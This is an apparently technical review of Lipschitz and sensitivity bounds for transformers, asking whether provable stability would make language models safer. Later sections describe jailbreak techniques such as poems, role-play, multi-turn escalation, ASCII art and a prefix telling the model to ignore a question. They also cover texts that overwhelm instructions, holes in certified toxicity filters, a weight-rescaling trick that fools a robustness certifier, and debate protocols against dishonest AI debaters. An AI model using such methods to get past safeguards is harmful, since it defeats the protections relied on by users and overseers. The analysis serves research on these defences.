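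The models that write text usually let each position attend only to earlier ones. For these, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a limit of

C · (ln n)^(D−1) / n

for D layers without layer normalization. The logarithms appear because the early positions have few tokens to average over. A change to the first token has an effect of about 1/j at position j, and averaging these effects over n positions gives about (ln n)/n. Each further layer adds another logarithm. Qiao and colleagues constructed transformers that reach this rate, so it can't be improved in general. But for 12 layers, (ln n)^11/n only falls below 1 beyond about 5 × 10^17 tokens.

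They conclude that no single transformer can do arithmetic of unlimited length with a fixed margin, even if it writes out its reasoning. They also tested models on 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations. GLM4.5-air got 72.9 percent right in one response, and 83.4 percent when a program had it carry out one operation at a time and wrote each result back into the expression. These expressions are far too short for the theorem to matter, so the experiment mostly shows that long calculations give a model many chances to make a mistake.

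In the 10-Lipschitz transformer, by contrast, dilution matters at ordinary lengths, because its attention scores stay between −1 and 1. To give one token in 1,000 half of the attention, the scores would have to range from about −3.5 to 3.5. Query and key matrices with norms between 1.9 and 2.8 would allow this. If every other matrix kept a norm of 1, these larger norms would raise the model's bound only from 10 to about 25, according to the formulas that Newhouse and colleagues use.

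So a tight bound and selective attention seem compatible in theory. No known published model combines the two, and the combination might not be enough for a good language model. Each attention layer in that design can add a vector of norm at most 1/72 to the running total, so the information it adds has to be carried as a small signal until the final scaling.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

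There is also evidence that transformers are biased toward functions that are not very sensitive. The usual measure is average sensitivity, the average number of symbols in a random string of zeros and ones that would change the answer if flipped alone. For a string of 101 symbols, it is 101 for parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), 1 for reporting the first symbol, and about 8 for majority (whether most symbols are ones).

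Hahn and Rofin showed in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that a transformer can fit a function like parity on long strings only at a very steep minimum of the loss, where slightly different weights give much worse results. Training rarely finds such minima. Kövér and colleagues measured the sensitivity of transformers with random weights and found it heavily skewed towards zero, and the skew persisted after training. A random function would change its answer for about half of all single-bit flips of its input, so the skew comes from the architecture.

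Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested this theory along with six others. Their small transformers could not fit even the training data for parity, which suggests that the obstacle is training rather than what the architecture can represent. Five pretrained language models also failed at parity when they had to answer without reasoning first. The small transformers learned majority, as the theory predicts. Average sensitivity correctly predicted the results for six of the nine tasks it covers. The other three, such as adding binary numbers, were all harder than it predicted.

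*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains that writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier to learn. If the model writes a running answer after each symbol, the next answer depends only on the previous one and one new symbol, so no single forward pass has to be sensitive to the whole string. Each pass must still respond fully to those two symbols, so the steps reduce average sensitivity but not how much one token must be able to change the output.

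A global Lipschitz bound restricts that largest change, and average sensitivity reveals little about it. For example, a model might have to decide whether all 20 symbols in a binary string are ones. Nearly every string contains several zeros, so flipping one symbol doesn't change the answer, and the average sensitivity is about 0.00004. But if all 20 are ones, any flip reverses the answer. A model that answers confidently in both cases needs as large a Lipschitz constant as one that computes parity.

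The preference for low average sensitivity therefore makes it plausible that most small edits barely change a good language model's output. It does not make a small global bound any more likely, because the bound must also hold for the rare prompt where one token changes the output completely. Average sensitivity is also measured over random strings, and real text is far from random. In real text, the word "not" may appear where it matters much more often than it would if it were inserted at random.

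### Training on impossible languages

*Scaling Makes It Possible* makes the most direct claim that a Lipschitz constraint helps a language model. It reports fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model separately on versions of English text, each altered by a rule that no human language follows, such as reversing every sentence or placing a verb's ending four words too late. The paper's Lipschitz-optimizer lowered perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain) by 4 to 7 percent, including from 5.07 to 4.81 for reversed text. The paper also reports that this optimizer achieved in 200 steps what took the ordinary optimizer 500.

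The optimizer clips the singular values of the weight matrices at a threshold, adds a penalty for large weights, and keeps the weights close to their values before fine-tuning. Any of these could have caused the improvement, and the last two are common ways to reduce overfitting. Perplexity also fell on randomly shuffled text, by 4 percent, even though that text has no consistent word order to learn. The comparison doesn't include a run of the new optimizer on unaltered English, so the gain may not be specific to impossible languages.

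The paper also doesn't calculate a Lipschitz bound for the finished model. Its theoretical argument multiplies the spectral norms of the layers and assumes that nothing else raises the bound, but standard attention has no global bound, and residual connections raise the bound of the layers they join. The paper also treats an altered sentence as a disturbance of the original, and says that a small Lipschitz constant keeps the model's outputs for the two close together. But a model that has learned reversed English must give different outputs for a sentence and its reversal, because the next word is usually different.

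## What sensitivity bounds have proved about actual transformers

Nobody has proved that a trained language model of useful size keeps its answer under every small edit to a prompt, but there are narrower proofs about trained transformers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on how often a small transformer correctly picks the largest of K numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network works. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern to exploit, which compound through the proof.

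### A text that drowns out another

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) studies when one text makes a model ignore another. The input consists of a fixed text, a free text of limited length, and a fixed last token such as a question mark. The fixed text overwhelms the model if greedy decoding gives the same next token for every possible free text.

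Their method uses an algorithm to compute an upper bound on the worst-case deviation, which is the largest distance between the model's outputs on any two allowed inputs. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the deviation does not divide the distance between outputs by the distance between inputs, which avoids the problem that different tokens are far apart. As in other certificates for greedy decoding, the top token cannot change if the bound is below half the margin. Here the margin can be measured at any one allowed input.

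Attention is the hard part to bound. For each position, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest attention scores that any allowed token could get from the last token. These extremes limit the share of attention that the free text can receive. Suppose 500 fixed tokens all score 0 and 26 free tokens score at most 1. The free text then gets at most 26e/(500 + 26e), or about 12 percent, of the attention. If the free tokens could score 10, the limit would be 99.9 percent and the proof would fail. Lipschitz bounds on the feed-forward layer and the last matrix then turn the limit on attention's output into a limit on the logits.

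Stambler and colleagues tested a narrower version of this on a one-layer transformer of width 512, trained on AG-News. The free text had to be a reordering of a given passage. One passage was a slightly garbled quotation from *Hamlet* with 26 words and punctuation marks, which has about 3 × 10^24 different orderings, too many to check by brute force. For some fixed texts, the algorithm proved that the model gives the same next token for every one of these orderings.

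The fixed texts were up to 500 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it". The bound on the deviation barely changed until the input reached about 180 tokens, where it dropped sharply, and it dropped sharply again near 350. The researchers also let the model continue writing, adding each new token to the fixed text. With the *Hamlet* passage and random or repeated fixed texts, the proof still succeeded at later steps. With news sentences and a longer passage from Hemingway, it failed after a few tokens.

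The theorem for arbitrary free text appears to have a gap. This model normalizes each embedding coordinate across all positions, so the free text changes the attention scores of the fixed tokens. The proof bounds the total attention on the fixed tokens but not how that total is divided among them. The tested version does not have this problem because it only reorders the free text, which leaves the averages unchanged. However, its printed formula omits the value matrix from a term whose derivation includes it. The experimental certificates are therefore reliable only if the code includes that matrix or the matrix does not enlarge the vectors.

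This kind of stability is often a defect. A model that gives the same answer for every ordering of a program cannot tell whether the program defines a variable before using it. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use an overwhelming text to make a model ignore part of its instructions.

They could extend the method to deeper models using Lipschitz constants, but they say the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. The theorem by Qiao and colleagues covers deep transformers. It implies that changing K tokens moves the output by at most K times the limit for one token, provided the last token stays the same. A short free text therefore has almost no effect once the text around it is long enough. But the limit contains a constant that Qiao and colleagues do not calculate, so we cannot use it to work out what length is enough for any particular model.

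### Adding up the errors of single blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with ordinary pretrained models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters in 22 blocks. The method replaces a block with an explicit version that a small, checkable program can run, and certifies how closely the two match. In the experiments, the replacements copy the original weights, so any mismatch comes only from numerical differences between that program and the one that runs the original model.

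A certificate lists the errors on a set of test prompts and guarantees nothing about other prompts. It also includes digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can repeat the measurement. For the larger models, a block typically passes if its output is within 0.01 of the original for at least 94 percent of tokens, and if the tokens whose loss barely changes account for at least 90 percent of the total loss. The TinyLlama tests used four prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251.

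To get from single blocks to a whole model, Andric proved a theorem in the proof checker Lean. Suppose each replacement differs from its block by at most ε on every input, and each block and its replacement have Lipschitz bound L. For three blocks, the final outputs then differ by at most

ε₁·L₂·L₃ + ε₂·L₃ + ε₃,

because each block stretches the error it receives and adds its own. If every ε is 0.01, the total is 0.03 when every L is 1, and 0.07 when every L is 2.

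The theorem is sound, but its conditions have not been shown to hold for TinyLlama. It requires error limits that hold for all inputs, but Andric measured the errors only on the test prompts. The Lipschitz bounds for attention come from the spectral norms of the weights, but a bound on dot-product attention must also account for the size of its inputs. For the feed-forward layers, a verification program proved local Lipschitz bounds of 1,100 to 1,900 within a ball of radius 1.

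Andric reports combined bounds for five blocks, ranging from 160,000 to 600,000. If all the later blocks had a bound of 160,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 10^107. The largest error observed anywhere in the model was 2.13. Two points 2.13 apart cannot both lie in a ball of radius 1, so the local bounds may not apply to them. Andric describes the whole-model result as conditional and claims no guarantee for all inputs.

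The theorem is hardly needed on the test prompts, because anyone can run both versions and compare their outputs. It would be useful for new prompts, but the errors of the individual blocks are unknown for those prompts.

Another of Andric's experiments gives a rare measurement of how a change spreads through a real language model. Reducing the feed-forward output of block 15 to a third changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final activations by up to 42.2. The change grew about tenfold over six blocks, while a Lipschitz bound of 160,000 per block would allow it to grow by a factor of about 10^31. The edit was large enough to affect behaviour, as the model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none. A different change could grow much more than tenfold.

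### Certificates against random rewording

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, prove guarantees that hold with a stated probability. They randomly altered prompts in ways a reader would ignore, such as adding typos and invisible characters or changing "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on tasks where the first generated token is the answer, and kept only tasks where the changes reduced accuracy. In the worst case, new formatting lowered Llama's accuracy on a question-answering task by 55 percentage points.

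One of their theorems applies to any part of a model that has a Lipschitz constant γ and produces a single number. Each of the part's n inputs receives independent random noise of at most c. For m given inputs, with probability at least 1 − φ, no output moves by more than

C + c·γ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ)),

where C is an upper limit on the average shift that the noise causes at any of those inputs. A second version replaces the Lipschitz constant with the variance of the output, so it also covers parts that have no Lipschitz constant.

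Zhou and colleagues call this average shift perturbation-induced bias and identify it as a major cause of lost robustness. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3. If rewording the prompt changes that lead by at most 1, the correct answer stays ahead. But if rewording also lowers the lead by 3 on average, about half of the reworded prompts may get a wrong answer.

They add that reducing the Lipschitz constant cannot restore robustness when the bias is large. That cannot be right if γ is measured in Euclidean length. The noise then has length at most c·√n, so no output can move by more than c·γ·√n. The bias is the average shift, so it cannot exceed this limit either, and a small γ guarantees a small bias. This limit is also always tighter than the theorem's, and it holds with certainty. With c = 0.01, γ = 1, n = 4,096, m = 70 and φ = 0.05, this limit is 0.64, while the theorem gives 2.55 plus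 the bias.

The experimental evidence for the bias does not depend on that theorem. Zhou and colleagues fitted a linear correction that predicts the shift in the logits and subtracts it. On average, this recovered 93 percent of the accuracy lost to new formatting for Qwen, 68 percent for Olmo and 20 percent for Llama. Llama's average would be 58 percent without one task on which the correction made accuracy much worse. The correction usually reduces accuracy on unaltered prompts.

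The proof behind the whole-answer certificates covers only the model's last matrix. The researchers ran the model on many altered versions of a prompt and recorded how far each moved the margin. If the original margin exceeds the expected drop plus an allowance for how much the drop varies, the prompt receives a certificate that at least 90 percent of random alterations leave the answer correct. The table gives the average percentage of prompts certified using Chebyshev's inequality.

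| Model | Formatting | Formatting, corrected | Typos and similar | Typos and similar, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 | 36.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 | 55.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

The models answered nearly all altered versions of certified prompts correctly, so the certificates held up well. But plain counting can give a similar guarantee. If a model correctly answers 29 out of 29 random alterations of a prompt, we can be 95 percent confident that it would correctly answer at least 90 percent of all such alterations. The theory saves work only if measurements on some prompts can replace measurements on new ones. Neither method protects against an attacker, who can search for the alterations that fail.

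Zhou and colleagues also extend the guarantee to new prompts from the same source, but small samples limit its strength. With 30 held-out prompts, the guaranteed accuracy could be at most 68 percent, even if all 30 were certified.

### A limit on what a prompt can store

A sensitivity bound can also prove that a model cannot do something. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* examines how many outputs a developer can control with the vectors used in prompt tuning.

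The proof counts possibilities. If the model has Lipschitz bound L, two prompts closer together than ε/L give outputs within ε of each other, so they are interchangeable at that precision. A bounded space has room for only so many prompts that are not interchangeable. If there are more possible lists of outputs than such prompts, most of the lists are out of reach. For vectors of length at most r, each prompt vector can control at most about

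ln(3Lr/ε) / ln(r/3ε)

output vectors. This holds for a transformer of any depth, and for every prompt of the given length, as long as the inputs are bounded.

Because L appears only inside a logarithm, a huge L weakens the limit surprisingly little. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.3 output vectors per prompt vector if L is 10, and 175 if L is 10^264, the bound for Newhouse and colleagues' largest model. However, a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, and counting those gives a limit of about 3.2 without any Lipschitz bound. At this precision, the theorem gives a tighter limit only if L is below about 220.

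Another theorem in the paper covers prompts of any length, but its bound includes L raised to the power of the embedding dimension. With 768 dimensions, L = 10 and the same r and ε, the theorem limits the model to about 10^1000 items. The paper presents this as a formal explanation of why models do worse on long prompts, but no real prompt could come near that limit.

The paper also argues that in a one-layer transformer, a prompt can reach only a small part of the space of possible outputs, because it can push the outputs for different inputs only in restricted directions. But the printed theorem needs correcting, since for one attention head and 768 dimensions it describes a subspace with 585,990 dimensions inside a space that has only 1,536.

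### How many layers a proof can cross

Small models, restricted inputs and local constants do not fully explain which of these proofs succeed. Small size helps explain the overwhelming result, and LipsLev, the edit-distance certificate for text classifiers, also works best with a single convolutional layer. But Zhou and colleagues issued certificates for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Restricted inputs are common to the positive guarantees but not to the results about what transformers cannot do. Local constants were not enough for BlockCert, whose local feed-forward bounds were already above 1,000.

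The number of attention layers that a proof has to cross explains more.

| Result | Model | Inputs covered | Attention layers crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming text, Stambler and colleagues | one layer | all reorderings of one passage | 1 |
| Single-block certificates, Andric | up to 3 billion parameters | tested prompts | none, errors measured |
| Whole-model bound, Andric | 1.1 billion parameters | all, if the conditions hold | 22 |
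| Answer certificates, Zhou and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion parameters | random alterations | none, effects sampled |
| Prompt-storage limit, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* | any depth | all bounded inputs | all |
| Dilution in long texts, Qiao and colleagues | any fixed depth | all | all |

The useful positive guarantees each cover at most one attention layer. Proofs that cover many layers have to multiply the layers' constants, which makes the whole-model bound for TinyLlama useless. Limits on what transformers can do remain useful despite this multiplication, because the prompt-storage limit depends on the logarithm of the product and the dilution theorem allows text long enough to outweigh it. Published bounds on chain-of-thought reasoning avoid the multiplication by assuming that each step shrinks the error.

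Enforced Lipschitz training directly limits this product. If every block had a bound of 1, the error bound from the theorem in BlockCert would be the sum of the blocks' errors. In some cases, those errors could also be bounded by proof instead of measured. For example, suppose compression changes one matrix in each of 12 blocks by 0.001 in norm. If the vectors entering those matrices never exceed norm 1, the total error is at most 0.012 before the logits are scaled, for every possible prompt. Nobody is known to have published such a proof for a language model, and the 10-Lipschitz transformer would be the natural one to try.

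## Would a provably stable model be a safer one?

Proving that a language model is safe would first require stating a property worth having, such as never giving instructions for making nerve gas. The proof would have to cover the inputs that people fear and hold for the program that runs on the server, not only for an idealized version of it. Careful engineering could probably meet the last requirement, but the other two are harder to meet with Lipschitz certificates.

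### A harmful answer can be stable

A Lipschitz certificate shows that a model's decision will stay the same under small changes to the input, not that the decision is right. Suppose a model is asked for nerve-gas instructions and scores "Sure" far above any other first word for its reply. The same theorem that can protect a refusal from small changes then implies that no small change to this request will make the model refuse. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the right answer while it runs, and that no current method comes close.

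A reviewer can supply the missing judgement one prompt at a time. If the reviewer confirms that the model refuses a request, a certificate extends that finding to every input within the radius, just as the bound on rare outputs extends a measured failure rate. The certificate therefore reduces testing only near prompts that a reviewer has already checked.

### Rewritten requests

People who want a model to break its rules often change much more than one word of a refused request. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists some of their techniques, which include putting the request into a poem or a role-play, leading up to it over several turns of conversation, and drawing the forbidden word in ASCII art and explaining how to read it.

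Current certificates do not cover even the simplest of Vassilev's examples, which adds 69 characters, including a trailing space, before a harmful request. The added text is two sentences that ask about the weather and then tell the model to ignore the question. LipsLev, the edit-distance certificate, covered two edits for about 14 percent of news items and ten edits for about 4 percent of longer articles. The max-token norm does not cover the example either, because it cannot compare prompts of different lengths.

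A distance based on meaning would place a reworded request close to the original. But a program would have to compute the meaning, probably with another neural network, and a proof would have to show that this network places every rewording near the original. It is unclear how to state that condition without defining "every rewording".

Certificates are better suited to inputs that an attacker can adjust continuously, such as images. Even then, the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, and can replace the whole image as easily as alter a few pixels.

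### Certifying a filter instead of the model

A more promising idea is to leave the language model unconstrained and certify a small classifier that screens its inputs or outputs. The classifier only has to give a stable yes or no, while a language model needs accurate next-token probabilities and must respond to every important word, which is hard under a tight bound. Small certified text classifiers already exist. For example, LipsLev correctly classified 87.3 percent of a set of real and fake news articles and certified them against one edit. Researchers could train the same kind of network to recognize harmful prompts.

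The filter could also block every prompt that it cannot certify as harmless, much as the network by Leino and colleagues abstains on inputs it cannot certify. If its certificates cover r edits, any prompt that gets through is more than r edits away from every prompt that the classifier labels harmful. An attacker whose original request is labeled harmful, even by a small margin, would therefore need more than r edits to disguise it. But if the results for harmless prompts matched those for the news articles, this rule would block more than a tenth of them to protect against a single changed character.

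Kezins, Ekka and Berrang (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a broader guarantee. They trained three filters for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They enclosed the internal vectors of known harmful prompts in a convex region, instead of counting edits, and used a verifier to check whether the filter flags every point inside it. When the region was a box, the verifier always found a point that the filter would let through, although all three filters seemed to do well in ordinary tests. They also report that robust coverage stayed at 90 percent for the GPT-2 filter and 80 percent for the Llama filter as the boundary varied, while BERT's fell to 55 percent at its optimal threshold.

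A box can fail this check even if the filter catches every harmful prompt. Suppose a filter flags a vector when its two entries add up to at least 3, and two known harmful prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The filter flags both, but the smallest box that contains them also contains (1, 1), which the filter lets through, though perhaps no text produces that vector. The holes that Kezins and colleagues found therefore show that the guarantee fails, but not that an attacker can write a prompt that exploits them. Even a successful proof would not have covered harmful prompts whose vectors fall outside the region, and a new style of attack may well produce such prompts.

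### A certifier that approved a vulnerable model

Even when a theorem is sound, errors in the program that applies it can produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such errors in the software that Leino and colleagues had published with their image classifiers.

The most damaging flaw affects networks with very small weights. The software estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 in every round by dividing it by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the software first adds a billionth to that length. If the vector is much shorter than a billionth, this addition makes the vector shrink from round to round, and the estimated norm comes out too low. For a layer whose only weight is 0.00001, the software computed a norm of about 0.0000094.

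To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without making it robust. It reached 98.45 percent accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the network remained as vulnerable as before, but the software's Lipschitz bound became tiny. The software reported that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. A developer could use the same trick to make a vulnerable model appear robust.

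The software also mishandled ties. If two scores tie for the highest, the slightest change can decide between them, so the certified radius should be zero. The software instead ignored any other score equal to the highest. When all the scores were equal, it had nothing left to compare and certified the answer at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for three image networks. Rounding caused the remaining flaw. For a toy network with weights around 10^−38, the software computed a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero, which certifies every answer at any radius.

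Fixing these flaws would not be enough, because power iteration measures the stretch of a single vector and so approaches the true norm from below. This is unsafe because a guarantee needs an estimate that is never too low. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never find that direction.

Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early makes a certificate weaker but never false. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then replaces M with MᵀM, whose singular values are the squares of M's, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Each further round squares the singular values again and takes one more square root, so the largest singular value increasingly dominates the result. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and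 (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.7082, the successive estimates are 7.0711, 6.7288 and 6.7083.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that a program meets its specification, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a digit-recognition network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74 percent of test answers at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified software. Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a modest CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each answer afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

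The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most layers add to their outputs), so it cannot yet check a transformer. Its proof also assumes that the network calculates with real numbers. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but the deployed network rounds its results.

### Do the language-model bounds include the overshoot?

The spectrally normalized matrices of Newhouse and colleagues exceeded their cap by around 10 percent, so a bound calculated from the cap would be false. The reported bounds were probably calculated from the trained weights instead. The method takes the norm of each matrix as input, and the three models with a cap of 8 have different bounds, whereas a calculation from the cap alone would give them the same one.

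However, Newhouse and colleagues do not say how they measured the norms. They must have used a fairly accurate method to notice the overshoot, but the training code estimates norms with two rounds of power iteration, and bounds computed from those estimates would be too low. This hardly matters for the largest model, whose bound is useless either way, but it could matter for the 10-Lipschitz model. Running a few rounds of Gram iteration on that model's final weights would show whether its bound is too low.

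### What has to be Lipschitz in a debate

Newhouse and colleagues cite only one AI safety protocol as a possible use for Lipschitz certificates, which comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The protocol is meant for work that is too long for people to check, such as a legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. One AI model does the work step by step, and a second looks for mistakes. If the second model objects to a step, people check only that step.

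The theory describes the work as a plan that calls for human judgement at some of its steps. People disagree, so each question has some probability of getting the answer yes. Let O be the actual judge, meaning the full set of these probabilities, and let O′ be any other judge. The plan is K-Lipschitz at O if

|P(plan accepts under O) − P(plan accepts under O′)| < K · d(O, O′),

where d(O, O′) is the largest difference between the two judges' probabilities on any question.

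Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning whose plan excludes any study with a clear flaw. The first model might estimate that three quarters of people would see a flaw in a particular study. If the second model disputes the estimate, human raters examine the study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

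The protocol needs the Lipschitz condition because raters cannot detect a very small error in such an estimate. A small K prevents these errors from adding up to a different conclusion, as they otherwise could in a plan with a million steps where every estimate is off by a millionth.

The size of K depends on how the plan combines the answers. Suppose the plan approves a contract only if raters accept all 1,000 clauses. If each clause has a 99.9 percent chance of acceptance, the contract passes 37 percent of the time. At 99.8 percent, it passes 14 percent of the time, so K is more than 230. If the plan instead followed the majority of 1,000 answers, each with a 90 percent chance of being yes, K would be about 2.3.

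The number of human answers needed grows with K², so debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for a 1,000-step task. Because the constants are also large, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K is 1, though the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theory is mainly about how the number of human answers grows, and for a fixed K it does not grow with the length of the task.

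A bound on a network's weights does not give K, because it limits how the network's output responds to its embeddings, while K limits how a conclusion depends on the judge's answers. The two would be connected if a language model read the answers as text and drew the conclusion from them. Then, if reversing answer i could change the probability of the conclusion by at most cᵢ, K would be at most the sum of all the cᵢ. But reversing an answer replaces a whole token, and the known bounds for language models rule out almost nothing for a change that large.

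A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps a condition of the same kind. It deals with a debater who breaks an easy question into parts that nobody can check. For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime even when nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that some range contains a factor, but neither can tell which.

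In the new protocol, a prover breaks the question into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, so a flaw that neither side can find no longer helps the prover.

An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ = 4. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but a dishonest prover still cannot win on average.

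Instability compounds across levels of the argument much as Lipschitz constants do across layers. With d levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), or about one four-millionth when ρ = 4 and d = 10. The estimator needs enough computing power to keep its errors smaller than this payoff.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint of this work was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. The main theorem on the 2023 protocol with uncertain judges has a proof in Lean, which makes an undetected mistake of this kind much less likely.

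In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their alternative uses a single model, but it also needs a form of stability. In most of their results, the conclusion must stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If that fraction is 1 percent, somebody must check on the order of 100 answers, multiplied by factors for confidence and for the structure of the task. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every task, because if a conclusion depends on every answer, somebody has to check them all.

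### The dispute over formal guarantees

Supporters of formal guarantees start with the limits of testing. Brau and colleagues write that testing against known cases "does not provide information nor guarantees about perturbations that are not tested". Their point is hard to dispute for small changes to images, where defences without a proof have repeatedly failed.

Some critics argue that guarantees become impossible as AI grows more capable. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls them "geometrically unreachable, computationally unverifiable, statistically unlearnable". It argues that people use AI precisely where nobody can list all the cases, and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. A Lipschitz certificate covers infinitely many inputs with a single inequality, so the argument goes too far if it is meant to rule out every proof about inputs that nobody can list. It is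 stronger when applied to the property itself, because nobody can list every harmful reply or write an exact rule that identifies them all. One remedy the paper proposes is to limit AI capability to a level where verification remains feasible. A tight weight cap is one such limit, and the 10-Lipschitz transformer shows how much capability a model can lose under it.

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced another impossibility proof, from the paper by Vassilev, who works there. He says in the announcement that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

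Vassilev's proof is about statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could confirm such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some prompt, and print that prompt. This program would contain only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to store when n is a million. It would be far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

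This argument does not support the conclusion about guardrails. The true statement that the checker cannot confirm concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter does not need to know it. Under Vassilev's definitions, the policy already blocks x, so the proof does not show that anything gets through. A filter that blocks every prompt is robust against all of them and needs only one rule. Such a filter is useless, but it shows that a valid impossibility theorem would have to account for how many harmless prompts a filter lets through.

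Vassilev's practical advice rests on better evidence, since new attacks keep succeeding against deployed systems. He recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that break their systems, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have. A certified filter could help without being universally robust, because attackers would have to rewrite a blocked request instead of altering a few characters. But rewriting a request takes little effort, especially for an attacker with a language model to do it.
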